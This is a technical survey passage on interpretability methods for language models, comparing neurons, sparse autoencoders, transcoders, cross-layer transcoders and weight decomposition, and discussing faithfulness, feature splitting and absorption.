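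Finally, the team checked whether the SAE feature merely reproduced a single neuron. They looked at the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and found Arabic script in only one passage for one neuron. Of that neuron's other 19 passages, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activity. Anyone who studied the layer one neuron at a time would therefore have missed the feature almost completely.

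The check rules out single neurons but not small groups of them. Neel Nanda looked for such groups in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their results. He trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that a single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features' decoder directions. Another 4% needed between two and ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread widely across neurons. However, more than half of his features fired very rarely and had almost the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

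The team ran similar tests on features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, an encoding that represents data as strings of letters and digits. The correlations between these features and their independent checks were 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The base64 figure is low partly because the check also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. Bricken and colleagues say they picked all four features because they were easy to analyse. The tests show that features can meet the first two conditions, a reliable description and a matching effect on predictions, but not how many do.

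### Rating ordinary features and neurons

The team made a broader comparison using human ratings, automated descriptions and a second copy of the model trained from a different random starting point. The last row of the table below shows the share of the layer's contribution to prediction that remains when the units replace the original activations.

| Measure | Features in A/1 | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
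| Median human rating, out of 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Average accuracy in predicting which tokens a unit promotes (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the most similar unit in the second copy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Share of the layer's loss reduction recovered | 79% | 100% |

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, gave the human ratings. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without being told which were which. For each unit, he tried to form a hypothesis about its meaning. He gave up to five points for how well the most active tokens fitted the hypothesis, and up to three each for his confidence in it, how specific it was, and the unit's effect on predictions. A zero meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis, and the median score for neurons was zero.

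A 12-point gap is too large to be explained by small errors of judgement. But the only rater belonged to the team, and someone who has looked at many features may recognise a neuron by how often it fires. In the automated test, which covered more units, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote a description of each unit from 49 examples and then predicted the unit's activation on 60 new nine-token passages. Twenty of these passages contained the tokens that most strongly activate the unit, but in other contexts, which helps to catch descriptions that are too broad. Claude predicted feature activations significantly better than neuron activations.

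A control experiment shows why the automated score needs support from other evidence. The team shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The median automated score for these features was higher than for A/1. Many of them fired on one particular token wherever it appeared, which is easy to describe and predict but reveals nothing about what the model learned. Jermyn's ratings, however, favoured the features from the trained model, and Claude's predictions of which tokens a feature promotes were no better than chance for the shuffled model. The 74% figure is therefore more informative than the activation scores about whether features reflect the model's computation, although it is less impressive.

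The agreement between the two copies of the model is harder to interpret. Each feature had thousands of candidates for its best match and each neuron only 512, so part of the difference between features and neurons may come from the number of candidates. Two features that fire on nearly the same tokens may also appear to have different effects. The activations of the two Arabic-script features correlate at 0.91, but their calculated effects on all possible next tokens correlate at only 0.23. The team attributes this to interference on tokens that were already very unlikely. When they counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, features that fired together also tended to have similar effects.

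### Was the comparison fair to neurons?

Neurons look better when researchers examine only the passages that activate them most. *Towards Monosemanticity* notes that many polysemantic neurons appear monosemantic at the top of their range, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites evidence that descriptions based only on top activations are fragile and easy to manipulate. For its human ratings, *Towards Monosemanticity* therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Its automated test also covered the whole range. This was the right choice because the first condition concerns when a unit is active, not just when it is most active. Someone who wants to know only what a unit's strongest activations mean could reasonably use a different test. A later comparison of neurons with features at their highest activations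 is more favourable to neurons.

A typical feature is almost always off in ordinary text, so sampling every activation level equally overrepresents the tokens on which it fires. When the team reweighted the automated scores to match natural frequencies, many features' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed relatively little. For example, a feature might fire on one token in 100,000 while its description wrongly predicts activity on one in 1,000. The description is right about 99.9% of tokens but produces about a hundred false alarms for every real activation. Neurons are active much more often, so a few false alarms affect their scores less. The low reweighted scores show that many of the descriptions are too loose for finding rare activations in a large body of text, but they don't show that the features are polysemantic.

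Excluding dead and very rare features also helped the SAE, because every neuron stayed in the comparison. But this removed only 11% of the features, too few to explain such a large difference between the medians.

A bigger uncertainty is whether this model's neurons are typical. A layer with 512 neurons has to process everything in the Pile, from legal texts to source code, which may force each neuron to represent more concepts than it would in a large model. But the OpenAI scores fell as models grew, so larger layers don't necessarily have clearer neurons. The comparison was fair for the layer studied, but results from one very small layer can't establish how neurons and features compare in general.

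### How much of the layer the features recover

The third condition requires the features together to explain a significant portion of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with A/1's reconstructions, the loss rose by 21% of the increase caused by setting the activations to zero. A/1 therefore recovered the other 79%, the figure in the table. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%, but a reader would have to interpret 256 features for every neuron in the layer.

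Both percentages probably overstate how much of the layer's work was recovered. The team considers setting the layer to zero an especially bad baseline, and mentions informal experiments in which a new model trained with only a small MLP reached similar percentages. Most of the recovered loss may therefore come from the easiest part of the layer's work, while the rest may depend on many rare features.

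Recovering the loss also doesn't require anyone to understand the features. A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with the value its written description predicts and measure the loss. Bricken and colleagues did not run this test, but they estimated that a simple version, for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. Their results therefore satisfy the third condition only weakly, because the features preserve much of the layer's effect but nobody had shown that the descriptions do.

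### Mixed results in deeper models

A month earlier, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had reported results on deeper models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mainly on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared SAE features with single coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two older techniques, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA), scoring 150 units of each type per layer with a slightly modified version of OpenAI's method. SAE features scored higher than the other units in the early layers, but by layer 4 of the smaller model they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

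The comparison by Cunningham and colleagues provides limited evidence about neurons, because the single coordinates they tested came from the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect them to be meaningful. They found these coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. The features' scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features listed for one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19.

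Their results do help with another doubt about the one-layer experiment, that features might look clearer than neurons only because there are more of them. Small dictionaries, with fewer features than the activations had dimensions, scored about as well as larger ones. The larger ones reconstructed the activations more accurately, so adding features mainly increased how much of the activity they covered.

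Cunningham and colleagues also tested what features do. Removing one that fires on apostrophes mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s", as in "let's". They also took sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", changed one of the names, and copied selected feature activations from the changed sentence into the model's run on the original. This moved the model's predictions towards those for the changed sentence, and it took fewer edits than using PCA directions. Reconstruction was much less successful. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the SAE's copy raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, making it as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

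The results on MLP layers, where features can be compared directly with neurons, were mixed. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many were dead, especially in the middle and later layers. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity causes this by confining the activations to a small part of the available space, so that a feature can easily get stuck pointing at a region the layer rarely uses. They planned to restart dead features during training, much as Bricken and colleagues did in the one-layer model.

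### From 4,096 features to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues expected cost to be the main obstacle in larger models. They estimated that a dictionary of one million features, or 100 per neuron for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the language model. In 2024, two AI companies trained much larger dictionaries. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then publicly available. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, and found that their measures of feature quality generally improved as dictionaries grew.

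Templeton and colleagues found interpretable features in a deployed model, which resolved doubts that the method would work beyond very small transformers. But their SAEs decomposed the residual stream in the middle of the model, so they could not compare neurons with features fitted to the same neurons' activations, as the one-layer experiment had.

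## Replacing the layer: transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE decomposes a vector at one point in the model. An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output can show that a feature is present there, but not how the layer produced it. To find that out, we would have to trace the layer's input features through its neurons to its output features, which is difficult because each neuron applies its own nonlinearity.

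Suppose a feature before the layer adds 1 to a neuron's input. If the rest of the text has brought that input to −3, the ReLU outputs zero with or without the feature. If the rest has brought it to 2, the feature raises the output by the full 1. The strength of the link therefore depends on the rest of the text, and a typical feature involves many neurons.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate the problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with a feature for Polish surnames. If removing this feature from one passage switches off a later feature, the two are linked in that passage. But English surnames might also activate the later feature, and the Polish-surname feature might be active in other passages without having this effect. Averaging over many passages shows a general tendency but no longer explains what happened in any one of them.

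### Imitating the layer

A transcoder gets around the neurons by learning to do the whole layer's job. It has the same equation as an SAE, with encoder directions eᵢ, activations fᵢ and decoder directions dᵢ, but a different training target. For a vector x entering the MLP layer, its output T(x) should match the layer's own output, so training minimises the average of

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

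A transcoder feature can therefore detect one thing and write another, as a neuron can.

Once transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, the link between two features becomes simple. Feature i in an earlier layer adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. Feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction eⱼ. Because the stream is a sum, the part of that dot product that comes directly from feature i is

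fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor varies with the input text, but the second is fixed by the transcoders' weights. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to feature j's input when feature i's activation is 4, and nothing when feature i is off. For links from one token position to another, Dunefsky and colleagues also include the attention layer's weights, but they take as given which positions the model attends to.

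The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder direction by each token's initial vector shows which tokens would activate the feature directly, without running the model on any text. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames.

Neurons have this property too. Neuron i adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, and a later neuron j takes the stream's dot product with kⱼ, so the direct link between them is aᵢ × (vᵢ · kⱼ). This link involves no approximation of the MLP layers. A transcoder therefore improves on an SAE by adding a usable connection between features, but its only possible advantages over neurons are that fewer units are active at once and that they are easier to describe. Getting those advantages means replacing the exact MLP computation with an approximation.

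### How transcoders compare with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B at a range of sparsity penalties. For a given number of active features, the transcoders raised the prediction loss no more than the SAEs did when inserted into the model. The transcoders' advantage seemed to grow in the larger models. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap.

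They also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, and were uncertain about 8 in each group. This difference is too small to favour either kind, and the raters saw only the passages that activated each feature most.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found a clearer difference with automated scores. A language model wrote a description of each feature from 40 examples drawn from across the feature's activation range. The same model then used the description for two tasks. In detection, it judged whether a passage activated the feature. In fuzzing, it judged whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Half of the test passages activated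 the feature, so guessing would score about 50%.

Paulo and colleagues also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the layer's input to its output, so the features don't have to reproduce the linear part of the layer's behaviour. The results below are for dictionaries with 32 active features per token.

| Model and measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
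| Pythia-160M, detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M, fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M, rise in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Gemma-2-2B, detection | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fuzzing | 80.5% | – | 84.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, rise in loss | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

In Pythia-160M, the ordinary transcoder had much clearer features than the SAE but raised the loss slightly more. Only the skip transcoder beat the SAE on both clarity and loss. But its linear map isn't made of features, so someone who reads only the features misses part of what replaces the layer. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting that map to future work.

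Some of the difference in scores may also come from what the encoder takes as input. Paulo and colleagues' SAEs encode the MLP layer's output, while their transcoders encode its input. In Dunefsky and colleagues' blind ratings, the SAE also encoded the layer's input, and the SAE and transcoder received nearly equal ratings. An MLP layer's input may simply be easier to describe than its output, but the blind ratings and the automated scores differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

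### The greater-than circuit

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced an important part of this behaviour to the MLP in layer 10 and studied its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same layer with a transcoder, using 100 versions of the prompt, one for each two-digit number.

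They ranked the transcoder's features by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept the top few and set the rest to zero. They did the same with the layer's neurons. They measured performance as the probability the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to earlier ones. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. A handful of features recovered most of the behaviour, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised all the years about equally, and removing it restored performance.

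The features were also easy to interpret. The three that varied most each fired on years in a certain range and promoted the years after it. This supports the first two conditions for a good unit together, since the description of when each feature fires fits its effect. But even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer on the task, so the features miss some of what the layer does here. The evidence also comes from a single task in a small model, and Dunefsky and colleagues say more systematic analysis would strengthen their case.

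In a stricter test, the researchers worked out what a feature responds to before looking at any text that activates it. For one feature in layer 8, they traced the connections back to a semicolon at the current token and to a year, a surname and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in lists of academic citations, and the passages that activated it most, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this.

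### One dictionary for all the layers

A model often strengthens the same concept over several layers. If we train a separate transcoder for each layer, the concept turns up as a chain of nearly identical features, each activating the next. To shorten these chains, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the cross-layer transcoder at Anthropic. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for that layer and for every later one. The approximation of the MLP output at layer L is the sum

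ŷ(L) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(L)

over all features i at layer L or earlier, where dᵢ(L) is feature i's decoder direction for layer L. All the layers train together. The loss adds up the squared errors at every layer, plus a penalty that grows with a feature's activation and with the combined length of its decoder directions.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1, and the average path length from the prompt to the prediction fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

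Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's public models. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

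They then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for that of every MLP layer and leaving the attention layers unchanged. This is much harder than replacing one layer, because each layer now receives the errors of the ones before it. The 18-layer model's replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To remove easy cases, the team kept only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Agreement can be far higher on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from the tasks under study. Because the two percentages were measured on such different text, comparing them gives little evidence about which transcoder is better.

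For comparison, the team made the original neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero, and tried many thresholds. On every metric, including reconstruction error and agreement with the original model, the thresholded neurons did substantially worse than separate transcoders, which did worse than the cross-layer transcoder.

This is good evidence that a few strongly active neurons are a poor substitute for a whole layer, but weaker evidence against neurons as units. The transcoders were trained to work with few active features, whereas the model was not trained to work without its weaker neuron activations. A threshold on activation also ignores the lengths of the neurons' output weights. Explaining one prediction requires only the neurons that matter for it, however strongly they activate. Arora and colleagues later used such neurons alone to trace a model's steps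 from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method can run on neurons and still give useful results.

### Error terms

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain the cases where it disagrees. For a single prompt, researchers can repair it by adding back whatever the transcoder missed. If y is the layer's real output and ŷ the approximation, the error term is

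ε = y − ŷ

and ŷ + ε is the real output again. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model, in contrast to the full one, which has no correction. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation steps at the values they had on that prompt. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, remove the unimportant parts and interpret the rest.

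The local replacement model gives exactly the same predictions as the original model on the prompt it was built for. Any dictionary, even a random one, would achieve this, because the error terms add back whatever the dictionary misses. The important measure is how much of the influence on the prediction passes through the error terms. Each error term appears in the graph as a node with no inputs and no description, so a path can't be traced back beyond it. In one graph, paths that avoided error terms carried 61% of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer.

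On unusual text, error terms can dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in garbled capitals and misspellings, for a program that steals passwords. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the garbled tokens was an error term, so they could not use the graph to trace what had led to the refusal.

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs also don't explain how those patterns are formed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature on the correct option. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because the important computation happened in attention. Other groups have still adopted the approach. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features, public software for building these graphs now supports several open models, including Gemma-2-2B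 and Qwen3-4B.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with no error on ordinary text might compute its outputs differently from the layer, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes activations, so a poor choice of features may make the computation hard to understand, but the activations still contain what the features describe. A transcoder models the computation itself, so it can describe a computation that the layer doesn't perform.

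Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU units per input do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random inputs finds those units. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was copies of one point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this point and output all three 1s together. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one active feature replaces three, but the original layer processes that point like any other.

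The error appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and it writes that value to each of the first three outputs, while the ordinary features stay off. For (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. For (0.9, 1, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 1, 1), because each of these outputs now depends on all three inputs rather than on only one, as in the layer.

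Olah suggests training transcoders to match both the layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in its input. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature. He calls the results very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where some of those responses are side effects of superposition.

Cross-layer transcoders have more ways to misrepresent a model's computation, because an early feature can write the results of later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tests this on a model whose mechanism is known because its weights were set by hand. The model has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer computes whether both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder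 reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Separate transcoders for each layer, which can't skip a layer, recovered the two steps.

A cross-layer transcoder that gets every answer right but the steps wrong can mislead us about the effect of an intervention. If we block what the first layer passes to the second, the real model fails, but a graph built from the cross-layer transcoder shows nothing passing between them and so predicts no effect.

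The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. A feature that writes a vector of length one to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, so its penalty is at most half the total for four separate features that write the same vectors.

Nobody knows the true mechanism in language models, so the evidence there is less direct. When Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer one often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the model appeared to have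 memorised the text. In the separate transcoders' graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to the answer, and reducing those features changed the prediction to "selling". In an invented licence, the same change pushed the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". These interventions make it unlikely that memorisation is the full explanation, but they don't establish that the rest of the separate transcoders' graph is right.

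Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and measured it by making the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for long chains of effects.

### Decomposing the weights instead

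Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid training an imitation of the layer and divide up the model's own weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points along v and writes a proportional amount of u. Neurons already decompose an MLP layer's first matrix this way, with v as a neuron's input weights and u pointing to that neuron alone. In the new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), a piece can write to many neurons at once, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

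Any matrix can be split into pieces in endless ways, so training has to select a useful split. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. Training pushes these values down so few pieces count as important. It also requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is weakened or deleted. Two pieces that cancel each other out can be deleted together without changing the predictions, but not separately, so both must count as important. There are too many combinations to try, so VPD samples some at random and searches for others that change the predictions most.

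Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use across its 24 matrices, with an average of 205 in use per token. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the important pieces active, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues then compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active units, however they counted the units. But VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output. When they trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders beat it under the conditions those transcoders were trained for.

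Those conditions mattered a great deal. During training, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss rose when transcoders were tested on the kind of input they were trained on, and when they were tested on the other kind.

| Method | Input to each layer: original | Input to each layer: with earlier errors |
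|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on input with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that imitated its layer faithfully would do about equally well in both columns. These transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors. Transcoders trained one at a time were steadier, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four. VPD's stability is better evidence of faithfulness than its original lead in sparsity, because its pieces are parts of the real weights and pass through the real neurons.

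Still, VPD meets its own requirement only partly. When a 20-step search chose the most damaging deletions it could find, they changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. With a 160-step search, the change was 25, effectively destroying the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, but they haven't settled how much is enough. The network that assigns importance is also wider than the model being analysed, and nobody has interpreted it. In a test where a language model had to spot the passage that didn't belong with the others, VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored pieces with low importance.

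It is also not yet clear how well the method works in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combined weight decomposition with transcoders, and the combination scored higher than several variants of VPD on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by the paper's own measures.

Training again from different random starting points gave noticeably different pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was only 0.28, or about 0.5 when they compared the u and v vectors individually. The vectors of separate transcoders had an average similarity of 0.81 when the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output, but only 0.44 when they were trained on final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one.

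## Splitting, absorption and disagreement between dictionaries

Researchers who study the same MLP layer study the same neurons, because the neurons are part of the model. If they each train an SAE on that layer, they may get different features, depending on the dictionary's width, its sparsity and even the random values that training starts from. These choices would matter little if features were the model's own units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit is made of smaller ones). SAE features do not fully meet any of these conditions, though some designs come closer than others.

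### Wider dictionaries divide concepts

In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' smaller dictionaries had a single feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had one feature for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. Both features are easy to describe, and together they cover the concept of starting with L.

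Splitting does more harm when the model uses the broad concept and the dictionary no longer has a feature for it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The punctuation direction is then only a component of each narrow feature's decoder direction. Someone reading the list of features could wrongly conclude that the model never groups the marks together.

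### Absorption on the first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues also found a less obvious problem while studying a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They used prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream at the word's token. They then looked for the feature closest to each probe in the public SAEs for that model. No SAE's features identified first letters as well as the probes did.

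In one layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the S probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

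Removing feature 1085, the feature for the word "short", changed the model's answer far more than removing any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first took the S component out of its decoder direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The feature therefore carried the information that "short" starts with S. They call this absorption, which happens when a broad feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover and narrower features supply its direction instead.

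A small calculation shows why sparsity favors this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation on "short" is s + w, and on any other S word it includes s but not w. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both cases exactly.

| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Features active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
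|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | s and w | 2 | 2 |
| With absorption | s and (s + w)/√2 | 1 | √2, or about 1.41 |

On S words other than "short", both dictionaries use only the first feature. If 25% of tokens start with S and 5% of all tokens are "short", absorption lowers the average number of active features per token from 0.30 to 0.25. An ordinary encoder can keep the first feature off on "short" by computing it as ReLU(s·x − w·x), which is 0 on "short" and 1 on other S words.

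Chanin and colleagues used the same percentages in a toy experiment with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including SAEs for Llama and Qwen models and both L1 and TopK designs. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main features are completely off and one other feature has a far larger effect than the rest. The measure also doesn't work in Gemma's later layers, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token. The same test can be applied to raw neurons, and Ye and colleagues include them in their benchmark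 comparison.

Absorption undermines the first condition for a good unit, that people can say when it is active. The description "starts with S" fits nearly every passage where feature 6510 fires, so a researcher who read only the passages that activate it most would not notice that it fails to fire on some words starting with S. The researcher has to look for those words separately.

### Why the training objective rules out hierarchies

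*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting and absorption follow from the L1 objective. Dorrell analyzes an ideal dictionary whose encoder always finds the best code, so the results don't depend on the weaknesses of a simple encoder.

The central result is a condition that any two features in an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Let θ be the angle between their decoder directions, f₂ the activation of the second feature and μ₂ its average. If the second feature is off on some tokens, then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

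(f₂ − μ₂)/μ₂

on the tokens where the first feature is off.

Suppose the first feature stands for dogs and the second for labradors. Whenever the dog feature is off, the labrador feature is off too, so f₂ is 0 and the expression is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two features must have the same direction. A dictionary with separate directions for dogs and labradors can therefore always be improved. In the "short" example, the separate directions s and w have cos θ = 0, so that dictionary does not meet the condition. Two independent, sparse features usually meet it, because the second still varies widely while the first is off.

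Splitting satisfies the condition by replacing the dog feature with one feature per breed. Absorption satisfies it by turning the dog feature into a feature for dogs that are not labradors. Both make the features mutually exclusive.

Splitting also does not stop at any natural level of detail. As in the earlier two-neuron example, one feature pointing straight at an activation can reconstruct it at a lower penalty than two features pointing to either side of it. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore has a separate feature for every direction from the decoder offset in which there are data.

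Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On text like the SAE's training data, no pair among about 3,700 sufficiently active features violated the condition. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and when the SAE received activations from other layers. For example, a feature for French loan words rarely fired on English text but fired so widely on French text that a grammatical feature never fired without it.

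The theory covers the L1 objective, and the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary. Even so, if an SAE has a "labrador" feature but no "dog" feature alongside it, we can infer little about whether the model has both concepts, because training would tend to remove that pairing even if it did.

### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving features from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They classed a feature in a wider dictionary as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in a narrower one.

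Narrow dictionaries miss some information entirely. Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the narrowest. Adding all 657 to the narrowest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of these features fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the narrowest dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature is active, the narrowest dictionary's error rises by 0.59 and the wider one's by 0.29.

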